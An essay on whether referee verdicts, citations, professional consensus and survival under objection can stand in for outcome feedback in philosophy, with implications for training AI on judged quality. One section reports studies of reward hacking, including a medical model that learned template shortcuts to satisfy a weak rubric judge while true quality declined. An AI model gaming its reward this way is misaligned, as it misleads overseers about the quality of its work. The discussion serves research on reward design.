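# Peer review, consensus and survival under objection as substitutes for outcome feedback in philosophy

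## What can stand in for outcomes in philosophy

Academic philosophers assess each other's work mainly by consulting other philosophers. Editors send manuscripts to referees, critics publish objections and authors answer them, later papers cite earlier ones, and over the decades a view gains or loses adherents. Engineers and physicians rely on colleagues in much the same way, but they also get outcome feedback, which is information from the world that shows whether a judgement was right, such as whether a bridge holds. Philosophers get very little of this, so they depend more heavily on each other's opinions. They have long worried about whether opinion can make up for the missing feedback, and the question now has practical importance for AI developers, who train models on judgements of quality wherever they lack an answer key.

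### The forecaster and the philosopher

A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. One day proves little, but after a few hundred such forecasts she can check whether it rained on about 70 per cent of those days. If it did, her forecasts are calibrated. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American forecasting programmes that forecasters can state such probabilities reliably. Bickel and Kim, in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 14 months of a US broadcaster's rain forecasts with the weather at 42 locations. Near-term forecasts between 40 and 90 per cent were well calibrated, but those below 30 or above 90 were not, and the forecasts as a whole overstated the chance of rain, especially from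 April to September.

Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists who had expected to disagree about expert intuition, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that trusting it requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and an expert who has had a real chance to learn them. Even weather forecasters predict routine rain and temperature better than hail. Feedback can also mislead. In one of their examples, an early twentieth-century physician often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. His hunches came true because he infected the patients by not washing his hands between them.

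A philosopher who defends compatibilism, the theory that people can have free will even if prior causes fix everything they do, can't test it against outcomes, because every choice that anyone makes fits both her theory and its rivals. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, attributes part of the difficulty to the premises of philosophical arguments, which are often definitions or value judgements that an opponent can deny more plausibly than an observation. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, compares philosophy with other fields that are hard to check, such as long-range prediction about AI, where people can at least grade older or shorter-run forecasts of the same kind. He thinks philosophy, and above all ethics, has no such workaround.

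Throughout her career, the compatibilist does get feedback on what referees and colleagues find convincing. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, that could make her skilled at producing convincing work. Whether it also makes her better at reaching true conclusions depends on how closely being convincing correlates with being true.

Outcomes are imperfect feedback. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess may come true and a well-supported forecast may fail. Most of this luck cancels out over hundreds of forecasts, but a theory of free will never produces even one settled outcome.

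### Four signals and their targets

A proxy signal is something observable that stands in for an outcome nobody can observe. Philosophy has four main proxy signals, and they do not all stand in for the same outcome.

Referees' verdicts are a proxy for an argument's soundness, mixed with a guess at its value to other researchers, because editors want papers that are both well argued and worth reading. A thesis or argument has dialectical survival if philosophers still defend it after critics have attacked it with objections and counterexamples. Dialectical survival is a proxy for soundness alone. *Counterexample and repair*, as *The Counterexample Game* (2026) describes it, has long been a core method of philosophy. Citation uptake, meaning how often and how soon later work cites a paper, is a proxy for value to other researchers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*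 (2024) explains that in science generally, citation counts stand in for impact, which in turn stands in for the real goal. Professional opinion, meaning the distribution of views among academic philosophers as surveys measure it, is the only one of the four signals that bears directly on whether a conclusion is true.

A philosophical work can easily meet one of these targets and miss another. A sound argument has true premises and valid reasoning, so its conclusion is true. But an argument's failure is weak evidence about its conclusion, because bad arguments for true claims are easy to write. A work's value depends even less on whether its argument is sound. The philosopher Frank Jackson devised the "knowledge argument" against physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and later decided that it fails. Other philosophers can still learn from it whether or not he was right to change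 his mind.

The target of a signal may matter, because some targets are easier to judge. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) say in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that people can evaluate arguments less contentiously than conclusions on conceptual questions. These questions have no accessible true answer and no agreed method of settling them, but arguments can still make progress on them.

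### Weak and strong evidence

A signal tracks truth to the extent that it favours true claims and sound arguments over false and unsound ones. The likelihood ratio turns this into a number. It is the chance of seeing the signal if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. To update, multiply the odds:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

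Suppose a reader gives a thesis a probability of 0.2 before looking at any signal, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A signal with a ratio of 1.2 raises the odds to 0.30 and the probability to only 0.23. A signal with a ratio of 5 raises the odds to 1.25 and the probability to 0.56, so the reader now thinks the thesis is slightly more likely than not.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 theses are true. If referees accept 60 per cent of papers with true theses and 50 per cent of papers with false ones, journals publish 120 true theses and 400 false ones. If referees accept 50 per cent and 10 per cent, journals publish 100 true theses and 80 false ones. The acceptance rate for true theses is higher in the first case, but the share of published theses that are true is higher in the second, because from a given pool that share depends only on the ratio of the two acceptance rates.

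Weak signals can add up. Nine signals with a ratio of 1.2 are together slightly stronger evidence than one with a ratio of 5, if they are independent given whether the claim is true. The four signals in philosophy are clearly not independent, because a referee's acceptance leads others to cite the paper, attack it and perhaps come to believe it.

A meteorologist can measure the likelihood ratio of a rain forecast by checking past records for how often rain was forecast on days when it rained and on days when it did not. Nobody can do the same for philosophy, because that would require sorting theses into true and false before counting how many of each were accepted. The ratio has to be estimated indirectly, from how people decide which theses to accept and what besides truth influences those decisions.

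### What a majority adds

Professional opinion has a mathematical argument in its favour. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the first jury theorem, a result stating when a majority of independent judges is more likely to be right than one judge. Take a yes-or-no question and an odd number *n* of judges. Assume competence: each judge has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half. Assume independence: one judge's being right makes no other judge more or less likely to be right. Then

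P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*. This probability grows with *n* and approaches 1. Later proofs replaced equal competence with average competence above one half by some fixed margin. Under that weaker condition the majority still approaches certainty, but there is no longer a guarantee that each enlargement of the group helps.

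If 101 judges are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If they are each right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 16 per cent of the time. Majority voting therefore amplifies a slight tendency to be wrong as much as a slight tendency to be right, and we can't tell from the vote alone which tendency the judges have.

If the judges in this example are as good at recognising false claims as true ones, endorsement by one judge with an accuracy of 0.55 has a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2. Endorsement by a majority of the 101 judges has a ratio of 0.84/0.16, or a little over 5.

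Independence fails more often than people expect. Secret ballots stop judges from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that shared evidence, concepts and methods still make their errors coincide. One repair is to assume only that judges are independent given those common causes, and to require that they be competent more often than not across the circumstances they might face. Larger groups still do better under this version, but their reliability levels off below certainty, at the probability that the shared circumstances point towards the truth plus half the probability that they point neither way.

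Suppose the shared evidence on a question has a 0.7 probability of being helpful, which gives each judge a 0.6 chance of being right, and a 0.3 probability of being misleading, which gives each a 0.4 chance. Average competence is then 0.54. Under Condorcet's original theorem, the majority of a large enough crowd would be almost certain to be right. Under the corrected theorem, its probability of being right rises no higher than 0.7, which gives a likelihood ratio of at most about 2.3 if the question is symmetrical between yes and no. The majority view among ten thousand philosophers who learned the subject from the same readings would therefore raise the reader's probability from 0.2 to at most about 0.37. Philosophers' competence is also disputed. Smith argues that, on many questions, there is no good reason to think their average exceeds one half.

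### From reading a score to training on it

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, some procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

When real events supply the reward, a language model learns from them much as a weather forecaster does. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to predict real events and rewarded it according to how they turned out. The model's Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, improved by 27 per cent, and its calibration error halved. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used more than 2,100 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket. Its small model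 narrowly beat all four frontier models tested, scoring 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better), at about a twentieth of the cost.

Nobody can write a reward based on outcomes for the free will debate. A common substitute is a reward model, which learns to predict a judgement. Developers then use its scores to train another model. The judgement is usually a person's choice between two answers, but it could equally be a referee's verdict or a citation count.

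Using a score as a reward is a different thing from reading it. Let a score be the sum of quality and an independent bias, say a taste for confident prose. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the quality to expect from a given score when both parts follow a normal distribution:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(bias))

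If quality and bias have equal variance, half of any expected gain from picking high scores is bias. For example, if each has a standard deviation of 1, the top 1 per cent of papers by score average 3.8 points above the mean, and only 1.9 of those points are quality. Yet the score correlates with quality at 0.71, high enough that most people would call it a good measure.

A reader who knows the variances can discount the score by half. This corrects for the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this form with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. But the discount is correct only while people write their papers without aiming for a high score.

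Training a model to raise its score from referees changes what it writes. Suppose that a point gained from the referees' bias takes a quarter of the effort of a point gained from quality. If the effort for each rises with the square of the gain, the least effortful way to raise the score takes four-fifths of the gain from bias. If effort rises in simple proportion, all of the gain comes from bias. Training can also change how well acceptance indicates that a thesis is true. When referees accept half of the papers with true theses and a tenth of those with false ones, acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 5. If a model is trained until they accept 90 per cent of its papers, whether the thesis is true or false, the ratio for those papers is 1.

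Reward hacking means raising a training score without improving what the score was meant to measure. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires that the true objective get worse. Gao and colleagues measured the stricter kind. They used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its scores, and optimised a language model against the small ones. The large model's score rose and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one that a small model scored highest, the large model's score followed the curve *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far selection has moved the output from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. That curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. Independent noise of the kind in the formula above can't produce a fall, so it can't be the only cause. The shape of the errors may be another. According to *Take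 Goodhart Seriously* (2025), when extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, hard selection on the proxy becomes useless, and in the worst regime harmful.

The same thing happens with rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model uses to judge answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a weaker judge and graded it during training with a stronger one. The weaker judge's score rose to 72 per cent. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent, about 240 steps into a 600-step run, and then declined. They suspect the model learned template-like shortcuts, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, which would satisfy "well-organized" whatever the answer contained.

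Better judges help, up to a point. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a medical model's newly gained rubric credits that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. This share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with a strong one. Even so, judges grading without the rubric preferred the model from before training, because the answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

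Both teams could check the training judge against a better judge, and in medicine the better judge can itself be checked against what happens to patients. A team training a model to write philosophy could hire better referees, but it could check their judgments only against other opinions.

### If some questions have no answer

Every calculation above assumes that a claim is true or false before anyone votes on it. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems, and Smith explicitly assumes that most philosophical questions have definite answers. Asking whether a signal tracks truth requires some version of this assumption. The one made here is that many philosophical questions, though perhaps not all, have answers.

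Carlsmith thinks the exceptions may be numerous, particularly in ethics. When people ask whether they may use pigs in medical experiments, there may be no single correct way to extend their existing moral practices to the case, only ways that they would or would not endorse on reflection. For a question like that, agreement might partly set the standard for a correct answer. A near-unanimous profession could not then be straightforwardly wrong, but its unanimity would not be evidence of anything further, and who counts as a member would matter a great deal.

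According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the jury theorems can apply to a moral standard that a society has constructed, as long as it was constructed before the vote. They do not require moral facts that hold independently of all human attitudes, but they do not work when the deliberation itself creates the standard. A model trained to win agreement on a question where that happens, and persuasive enough to shift the profession's view, would help create the standard by which philosophers then judged it.

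Even if there were no moral facts, philosophers could still check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, because that is a matter of logic. An objection that exposes a contradiction in a moral theory would also still count against the theory.

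## How referees judge philosophy papers and what their verdicts favour

### From submission to verdict

*Ergo*, an online philosophy journal, practises triple-anonymous review. The area editor and referees do not know the author's name, the author does not know theirs, and only the managing editors know everyone's. Before submitting a paper, the author removes all identifying information, including from the file's metadata. Under the journal's *Peer Review Policy*, nobody may try to identify an author, for instance by searching for the paper's title online.

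The area editor reads the paper and rejects it if she thinks it has less than an even chance of acceptance. Editors reject about two thirds of submissions at this stage, and need not send the author any comments. The rest go to referees, who each recommend acceptance, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection, and give their reasons. Referees and editors should ask for major revisions only if the revised paper would have at least a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, and for minor revisions only if it would have at least a 90 per cent chance. The revised paper goes back to the same editor and preferably to the same referees, and this time the editor must recommend acceptance or rejection.

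An *Ergo* editor may reject a paper after one negative report but needs at least two reports for any other decision. A rule like this makes acceptance harder to get and more informative. Suppose a referee approves 60 per cent of sound papers and 30 per cent of unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. If two such referees judge independently and both must approve, 36 per cent of the sound papers and 9 per cent of the unsound ones get through, a ratio of 4. But the journal then rejects 64 per cent of the sound papers that reach its referees.

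Editors often struggle to find referees. In 2024, the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* sent out 1,471 invitations to review and received 598 acceptances (*Annual Report 2024*, 2025). The people who accept may not be typical of the field. They may have more time, or stronger feelings about the paper's thesis.

Rejected authors usually try another journal. Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2022) point out in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* that the new journal normally ignores all the earlier reports. Publication is therefore weaker evidence that a paper is sound when authors keep resubmitting. Suppose every journal accepts 20 per cent of sound papers and 4 per cent of unsound ones, and each verdict is independent of the last. A sound paper is then five times as likely as an unsound one to be accepted at any one journal. After up to ten attempts, 89 per cent of the sound papers have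 been published, but so have 34 per cent of the unsound ones, and a sound paper is only a little over 2.6 times as likely to have been published. Authors may improve their papers between attempts, but a reader who finds a paper in a journal can't tell how many other journals rejected it.

### Acceptance rates

The most prestigious journals accept very few papers. PJIP (2024), a project that collects statistics on philosophy journals, gives acceptance rates for 2023 of 1.5 per cent at *Ethics*, 2.2 per cent at *The Philosophical Review* and 3.3 per cent at *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. The average over 50 journals was much higher, at 21.1 per cent. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* reported 10 per cent for 2024, when it received 486 new papers and 121 resubmissions.

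Acceptance rates depend a good deal on who is counting and when. The Journal of Philosophy reports that it received 238 submissions between March and May 2024 and accepted four, a rate it gives as 1.6 per cent. *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reported that by July the journal had accepted one of the 403 papers it received in the first half of 2025. The post soon carried a correction, because the count left out papers submitted in 2024 and accepted in 2025, and 108 of the 403 were still in progress. Following one year's submissions until nearly all of them have a decision gives a fairer figure. In the comments on the post, David Wallace did this for *Ethics*, which received 510 papers in 2022 and had accepted 10 of them by April 2024, with one still undecided.

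Authors' own reports can overstate acceptance rates. On the APA's survey page for the *Journal of Philosophy*, where authors enter the outcomes of their submissions, the acceptance rate is 21.55 per cent, about thirteen times the journal's figure. Presumably authors are more willing to report acceptances than rejections.

Low acceptance rates are partly due to limited space. *The Journal of Philosophy* publishes about thirty papers a year, and in January 2026 it stopped taking new submissions to work through a backlog of accepted papers. If submissions doubled and the number of pages stayed the same, the acceptance rate would halve even if the referees judged no better than before. A journal that chose its thirty papers at random would have the same rate, but acceptance there would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Researchers have mostly tested whether referees do better than a lottery by looking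 at how often referees agree with each other.

### How far referees agree

Two referees who reject almost everything will agree most of the time even if they never read the papers. Kappa, the usual measure of referee agreement, corrects for this. It has the general form that Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, gives for statistics of this kind:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

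Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but chose papers independently. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance.

Suppose each referee accepts 10 per cent of papers. By chance they would both accept 1 per cent and both reject 81 per cent, agreeing on 82 per cent in total. If they actually agree on 86 per cent, they achieve 4 of the 18 percentage points of agreement possible beyond chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.22. Out of 100 papers, they both accept 3, both reject 83 and split over 14. When one referee accepts a paper, the other accepts it 30 per cent of the time. That is three times the rate for papers in general, but the other referee will still probably reject it.

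Real referees agree slightly less than this. In *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (2010), Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel pooled 48 studies and found an average kappa of 0.17. Those studies come mainly from medicine and the natural and social sciences. Researchers have rarely studied refereeing in philosophy, so the figure is at best a rough guide to it.

Referees disagree partly because some are stricter than others. Daily Nous' *Does Referee Gender Make a Difference?* (2017) reports that Jonathan Weisberg, a managing editor of *Ergo*, found in the journal's records that women recommended rejection or major revisions more often than men did. Individuals differ much more widely. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing*, Kenny Easwaran counted 6 recommendations to reject among 31 reports written in 2023. Wallace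 put his own rejection rate at about 75 per cent, and an anonymous referee had rejected almost all of several dozen papers. These referees were reading different papers, though, and William D'Alessandro suggested that editors may send the more promising ones to better-known referees.

Still, a difference in strictness alone can produce a low kappa. If two referees rank a set of papers in exactly the same order, but one rejects the bottom 20 per cent and the other the bottom 75 per cent, their verdicts agree on 45 per cent of the papers, against 35 per cent expected by chance, and their kappa is 0.15.

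Referees may also agree about whether a paper is correct but disagree about whether it is interesting. This matters for the debate over whether mathematics is an epistemic exception, as some philosophers think, because the correctness of a proof seems to leave less room for opinion than claims in other fields do. *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers* argues that comparing the kappa of mathematical referees with that of other referees cannot detect such an exception, partly because a verdict on a proof combines a judgement of correctness with other judgements that are not exceptional. For example, suppose half of the proofs that a journal receives are correct, and both referees can tell exactly which. Each accepts a fifth of the correct ones, based on tastes that are independent of the other's. Neither ever accepts a faulty proof, but their kappa is only 0.11.

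It matters a great deal what referees disagree about. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality*, a study of refereeing at the journal *SciPost Physics*, points out that published research may be fairly safe from errors if referees disagree mostly about originality and significance, since rigour is the least subjective of the three. Wray (2025), in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat*, thinks critics have made too much of low agreement, because peer review is effective at finding mistakes. This seems right, though incomplete. If one referee finds a mistake that the other missed, they disagree, and the journal is better off for asking both.

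It is less clear how far the defence applies to philosophy. Referees can catch an invalid inference or a misreading of a text. Wallace attributes most of his rejections to technical errors that invalidate the paper, though he adds that this may be specific to some subfields. In other subfields, the alleged mistake is often a premise that the referee rejects but other competent philosophers accept.

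Acceptance can be good evidence that a paper is sound even when agreement between referees is low. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 papers are sound, and that two referees each accept 70 of the sound papers and 30 of the unsound ones. If their verdicts are independent within each group, their kappa is about 0.17, the same as in the meta-analysis. Yet acceptance by either referee has a likelihood ratio of more than 9, because each accepts 35 per cent of the sound papers and less than 4 per cent of the unsound ones. Such referees are bad at recognising sound papers, since each rejects 130 of the 200.

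If the 200 papers in the example were fashionable instead of sound, and fashionable papers were sound no more often than others, kappa would still be 0.17, but acceptance would have a likelihood ratio of 1 for soundness. Unjournal likewise notes that its evaluators' scores might correlate because the evaluators share a prejudice or misread a paper in the same way. We can't tell the two cases apart without knowing what referees favour.

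### Approaches, names and opinions

In *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy* (2017), Katzav and Vaesen describe how *Mind*, a leading journal, largely stopped publishing British idealism while the school was still active. British idealists held that reality is ultimately mind-like. G. E. Moore edited *Mind* from 1921 until Gilbert Ryle took over in 1948, and in his first years he published idealists alongside their critics. From 1926 until at least 1940, he published only three full-length papers in favour of absolute idealism, which takes reality to be a single whole, and none in favour of pluralistic idealism, which takes it to be a community of minds. *Mind* also published less philosophical psychology, going from at least twelve full-length papers in 1920–1923 to eight in 1926–1939.

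Katzav and Vaesen attribute the change at *Mind* to Moore, because it was sudden and he decided on submissions more or less alone. Another explanation would be that idealism had lost the argument. Geoffrey Warnock, writing for the journal's centenary, described a battle between radically different kinds of philosophy in the 1930s, followed by a new orthodoxy during the war. Katzav and Vaesen reply that no such battle took place in *Mind*, where idealism by then appeared mostly as a target of criticism. Other British journals kept publishing idealists, and the school remained productive until at least the 1950s.

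Their case about Moore is fairly convincing, although we can't tell from counts of published papers whether an editor rejected work or never received it, and both probably happened. When Ryle criticised R. G. Collingwood in *Mind* in 1935, Collingwood answered by letter and remarked that no editor would consider publishing the reply.

Their extension of the argument to the present is more speculative. They think today's leading journals demand an adversarial style of argument and treat the positions of certain authors as the default. They also expect editors to choose referees who share their commitments, and so to get verdicts much like their own. Anonymity would not prevent editors from choosing referees this way, and doing so would raise kappa.

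Anyone who counted the papers in *Mind* in 1935 and concluded that dozens of philosophers had independently given up on idealism would have been counting Moore's opinion many times over. Moore's partisanship doesn't show that idealism was true. If he was right that it was false, his partisanship may even have raised the share of true theses in *Mind*.

Referees may also favour authors with prestigious names or affiliations. Helen De Cruz argued in *Prestige Bias* (2018) that this favouritism distorts philosophers' judgements of quality throughout the profession and works against women, philosophers of colour and people from poorer backgrounds. The best experimental evidence comes from other fields. Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and Novice*, asked researchers to review a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only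 the laureate's name, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 65 per cent of those who saw only the junior author's name. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) found a smaller effect at a computer science conference, where reviewers who could see authors' names were more likely than those who couldn't to recommend papers by famous authors or from top universities and companies.

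Triple-anonymous journals should suffer much less from this bias than the finance experiment would suggest, because their referees aren't told the author's name. Some bias remains, since referees sometimes recognise a paper from a conference or a draft online, and well-connected authors get better comments before they submit. Other disadvantages also arise mainly outside the referees' reports. According to Daily Nous' *Women in Philosophy Journals*, submissions by women were as likely to succeed as submissions by men at the journals under study, but women wrote only 12 to 16 per cent of the submissions at three journals that released figures. At the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 2024, authors who were not fluent in English had a slightly lower acceptance rate than fluent ones (9 against 11 per cent), but a slightly higher one among papers that got past the editor's first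 screening (22 against 19 per cent). Those percentages are based on small numbers, and equal acceptance rates would not rule out bias if one group's papers were better on average.

Referees can see a paper's thesis even when review is anonymous. Every philosophical argument has gaps, and a referee who finds the conclusion plausible is more likely to treat a gap as fixable in revision. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent journal reviewers manuscripts that described the same procedure with different results. The reviewers were much harder on results that contradicted their own theoretical views. The evidence for philosophy is mostly anecdotal. One commenter on Daily Nous reported far nastier reviews for papers with right-wing conclusions than for earlier left-wing ones, and another replied that the real bias was towards centrist liberalism, but neither had data.

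A referee who thinks a thesis very improbable can rationally suspect that an argument for it has a hidden flaw. But her verdict then repeats an opinion she held before she read the paper. If most philosophers reject a view and journals publish few papers defending it, we can't treat the shortage of papers as independent evidence that those philosophers are right.

A work's reputation changes how people later read it, so it is hard to say when referees have made a mistake. The philosopher Jason Stanley has written that his book *Knowledge and Practical Interests* grew out of a paper that three of the four most prestigious journals had rejected. The same journals later published papers about the book, which became one of the most cited works in their pages. The referees may have been wrong to reject the paper, but they had only a manuscript, which Stanley may have improved before the book came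 out. Later readers knew that Oxford University Press had published the book and that their colleagues were arguing about it. Some of its importance may also have come from that debate, which no referee could have judged in advance.

### Rejection by objection

Some referees reject papers simply because they can think of an objection. Richard Yetter Chappell, whose proposals started the discussion of refereeing on Daily Nous, believes that reports in philosophy systematically put too much weight on the referee's own, often idiosyncratic, judgement of whether the argument succeeds. He wants referees to ask instead how interesting and original the paper is, whether most other experts would share their verdict on its arguments, and how likely a well-informed agnostic would be to shift her credence after reading it. He concedes that nobody really knows how influential the habit of hunting for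 objections is.

Sydney Penner admitted to dwelling on objections in referee reports and offered a good explanation for it. A referee can often find an objection with little knowledge from outside the paper, but she has to know the literature to judge whether the paper is original. She is therefore surer of her objections than of her praise.

The referee who had rejected nearly everything defended doing so and denied ever rejecting a paper out of disagreement. The referee's stated reasons were always that the author had ignored existing work, failed to address obvious objections or organised the paper badly. Another commenter replied that an objection obvious to one referee may not be obvious to others, which is hard to dismiss given how little referees agree elsewhere.

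Authors can reduce their risk of rejection by claiming less. Suppose each contestable step in an argument has a 10 per cent chance of provoking an objection that a given referee considers fatal. A paper with three such steps gets past two independent referees 53 per cent of the time, and a paper with ten does so 12 per cent of the time. Someone who needs publications to get a job would be wise to write the three-step paper and use the remaining space to answer anticipated objections.

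Many philosophers complain that this is what the journals now contain. One commenter on Daily Nous found it hard to imagine a journal accepting W. V. Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", a 1951 classic whose arguments many readers find sloppy. As a referee, Easwaran would have liked to tell Quine to shorten the first four sections, because Easwaran thought the fifth, on the web of belief, was the eye-opening part. But Easwaran noted that people find it easier to engage with arguments and ask for more precision in them.

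Referees who prefer cautious papers may well increase the proportion of published theses that are true, because a modest claim is at least as likely to be true as a bolder claim that entails it. But the claims they select were already fairly probable before anyone argued for them, so readers learn less from the papers.

Chappell also proposes that referees estimate whether a paper will be widely cited, taught in graduate seminars or still remembered in a century. He thinks a high score is enough to justify publication in a top journal, whatever else a referee dislikes. That may be a sensible way to run a journal, but a referee who followed it would be forecasting the paper's influence, and her verdict would carry less information about whether the argument is sound.

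### Papers that nobody believes

A philosopher may publish a paper without believing its conclusion, so a published paper does not guarantee even one vote for that conclusion. Alexandra Plakias argued in *Publishing Without Belief* (2019) that there is nothing wrong with publishing philosophical work one does not believe. Philosophers might do so to explore a neglected position, or because they have found a clever argument for it and need a publication.

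If it is acceptable for philosophers to publish arguments for views they don't hold, the number of papers in favour of a view is a poor measure of how many people hold it. Referees who recommend a paper don't necessarily agree with it either, because their task is to judge whether it is good enough to publish. The strict referee on Daily Nous had some substantial disagreement with most of the papers they gave a favourable recommendation. A journal could therefore publish an argument for a thesis that the author, both referees and the editor all think is false, without any of them doing their job badly.

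This removes one safeguard, though it does not make the argument any worse, since soundness does not depend on sincerity. A philosopher who wants to know whether a thesis is true has a reason to look for flaws in her own argument even if no referee would notice them. One who only wants to publish can stop looking once she is confident that the referees won't find any.

### Publishing first and reviewing afterwards

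Heesen and Bright (2021), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, propose abolishing review before publication in both the sciences and the humanities. Authors would post papers online when they thought them ready and update them in response to comments. Journals would then select collections from work already public, with whatever reviewing they liked. Parts of mathematics and physics already work much this way.

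They compare the two systems criterion by criterion. They expect abolition to help on several, including how quickly researchers learn of each other's results, and to make little difference to how well the system sorts papers by merit, detects fraud or resists fads. They think the evidence is too thin to say how abolition would affect the assurance that peer review gives outsiders, or whether unknown authors would lose the audience that anonymous review can win them. Refereeing also takes a great deal of time that researchers could spend on research. Since they find no criterion on which the present system demonstrably does better, they conclude that abolition is preferable on present evidence, however one weighs the criteria.

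The conclusion depends on counting every undecided criterion as neutral. A likely but unmeasured harm would therefore count for nothing, even if it outweighed all the benefits. Heesen and Bright acknowledge this uncertainty and call for more research. In his reply, *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022), Rowbottom objects that they leave out some ways prepublication review may help to avoid bias, as well as the disadvantages of the transition and of having many more published papers.

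For philosophy, the point about bias seems the strongest of the three. Anonymous referees are among the few readers who judge a paper without knowing who wrote it. If philosophers react to names as the finance reviewers did, showing everyone the author's name from the first day would remove an important check on bias. This is a reason to keep anonymous reading somewhere in the process, though not necessarily before publication.

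Bright and Heesen's earlier paper treated the two systems as tied at sorting papers by merit. In a later paper with Marcus Arvan, they argue that open, crowd-sourced review would sort them better, because each paper would have more reviewers and, by the jury theorem, larger groups of competent judges are more reliable. Their argument does not require philosophers to spend more time refereeing, since public reviews accumulate, whereas at present each new journal starts without the previous one's reports. Their proposal also allows for anonymity, for instance by withholding the author's name for an initial period.

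The argument assumes that researchers recognise quality better than chance and broadly agree on what it is. Arvan and colleagues reply to doubters that anyone impressed by where a paper was published already assumes both. This reply is effective against defenders of journals, but it gives sceptics about refereeing no reason to accept either assumption. If both assumptions hold, the theorem implies that the crowd's judgement will tend towards whatever the field means by quality. Arvan and colleagues count a paper's topic and importance as part of its quality, along with its execution, so a high-quality paper could still have a false conclusion.

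The other difficulty is that public reviewers can read each other's reviews, so their verdicts may not be independent. Suppose each reviewer is right about a paper 60 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of fifteen about 79 per cent. But if all fifteen followed whoever posted first, they would be right only 60 per cent of the time, which is worse than three independent referees. If the fifteen followed the first review on some papers and judged independently on the rest, they would do worse than the three only if they followed on more than about three quarters of the papers. Asking people to submit their reviews before seeing any others would prevent most of the copying.

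The case for open review also depends on enough people reviewing each paper. As evidence that they would, Arvan and colleagues cite a theory of everything by a physicist who had left academia, which online discussion found to be flawed, and a roughly 500-page proof of the abc conjecture, whose possible gaps mathematicians debated for years before a journal accepted it. But both papers made spectacular claims, and a competent paper on a minor point in the theory of reference might get no reviews. Arvan and colleagues accept that their evidence is anecdotal, and that their argument would favour journals if open review brought in fewer reviewers per paper.

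Keeping reviews secret at first would not help with errors that reviewers share because they had the same education or consulted the same AI system, though *Ethics* now forbids its referees to use AI tools for any part of a report and expects an independent assessment from each, according to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*. With the figures from the earlier example of misleading shared evidence, three referees are right about 56 per cent of the time overall and fifteen about 61 per cent, so the larger group loses most of its advantage.

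## What it shows when an argument survives objections

After a paper is published, anyone who thinks its thesis is false can try to refute it, as its referees may already have done. Critics often describe a case, real or imaginary, in which the thesis seems to give the wrong answer. Its defenders can then drop the thesis, revise it to exclude the case, or keep it and accept the odd result. Critics look for problems with whatever remains, and the exchange can go on for decades. If philosophers still defend the thesis, how strongly its survival supports it depends on how likely critics would have been to defeat it if it were false, compared with if it were true.

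### Gettier's cases and the repairs

The most famous example started with a three-page paper, Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). Many philosophers had thought that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning a true belief that the person has good reason to hold. Gettier described two cases that fit this definition but do not seem to be knowledge.

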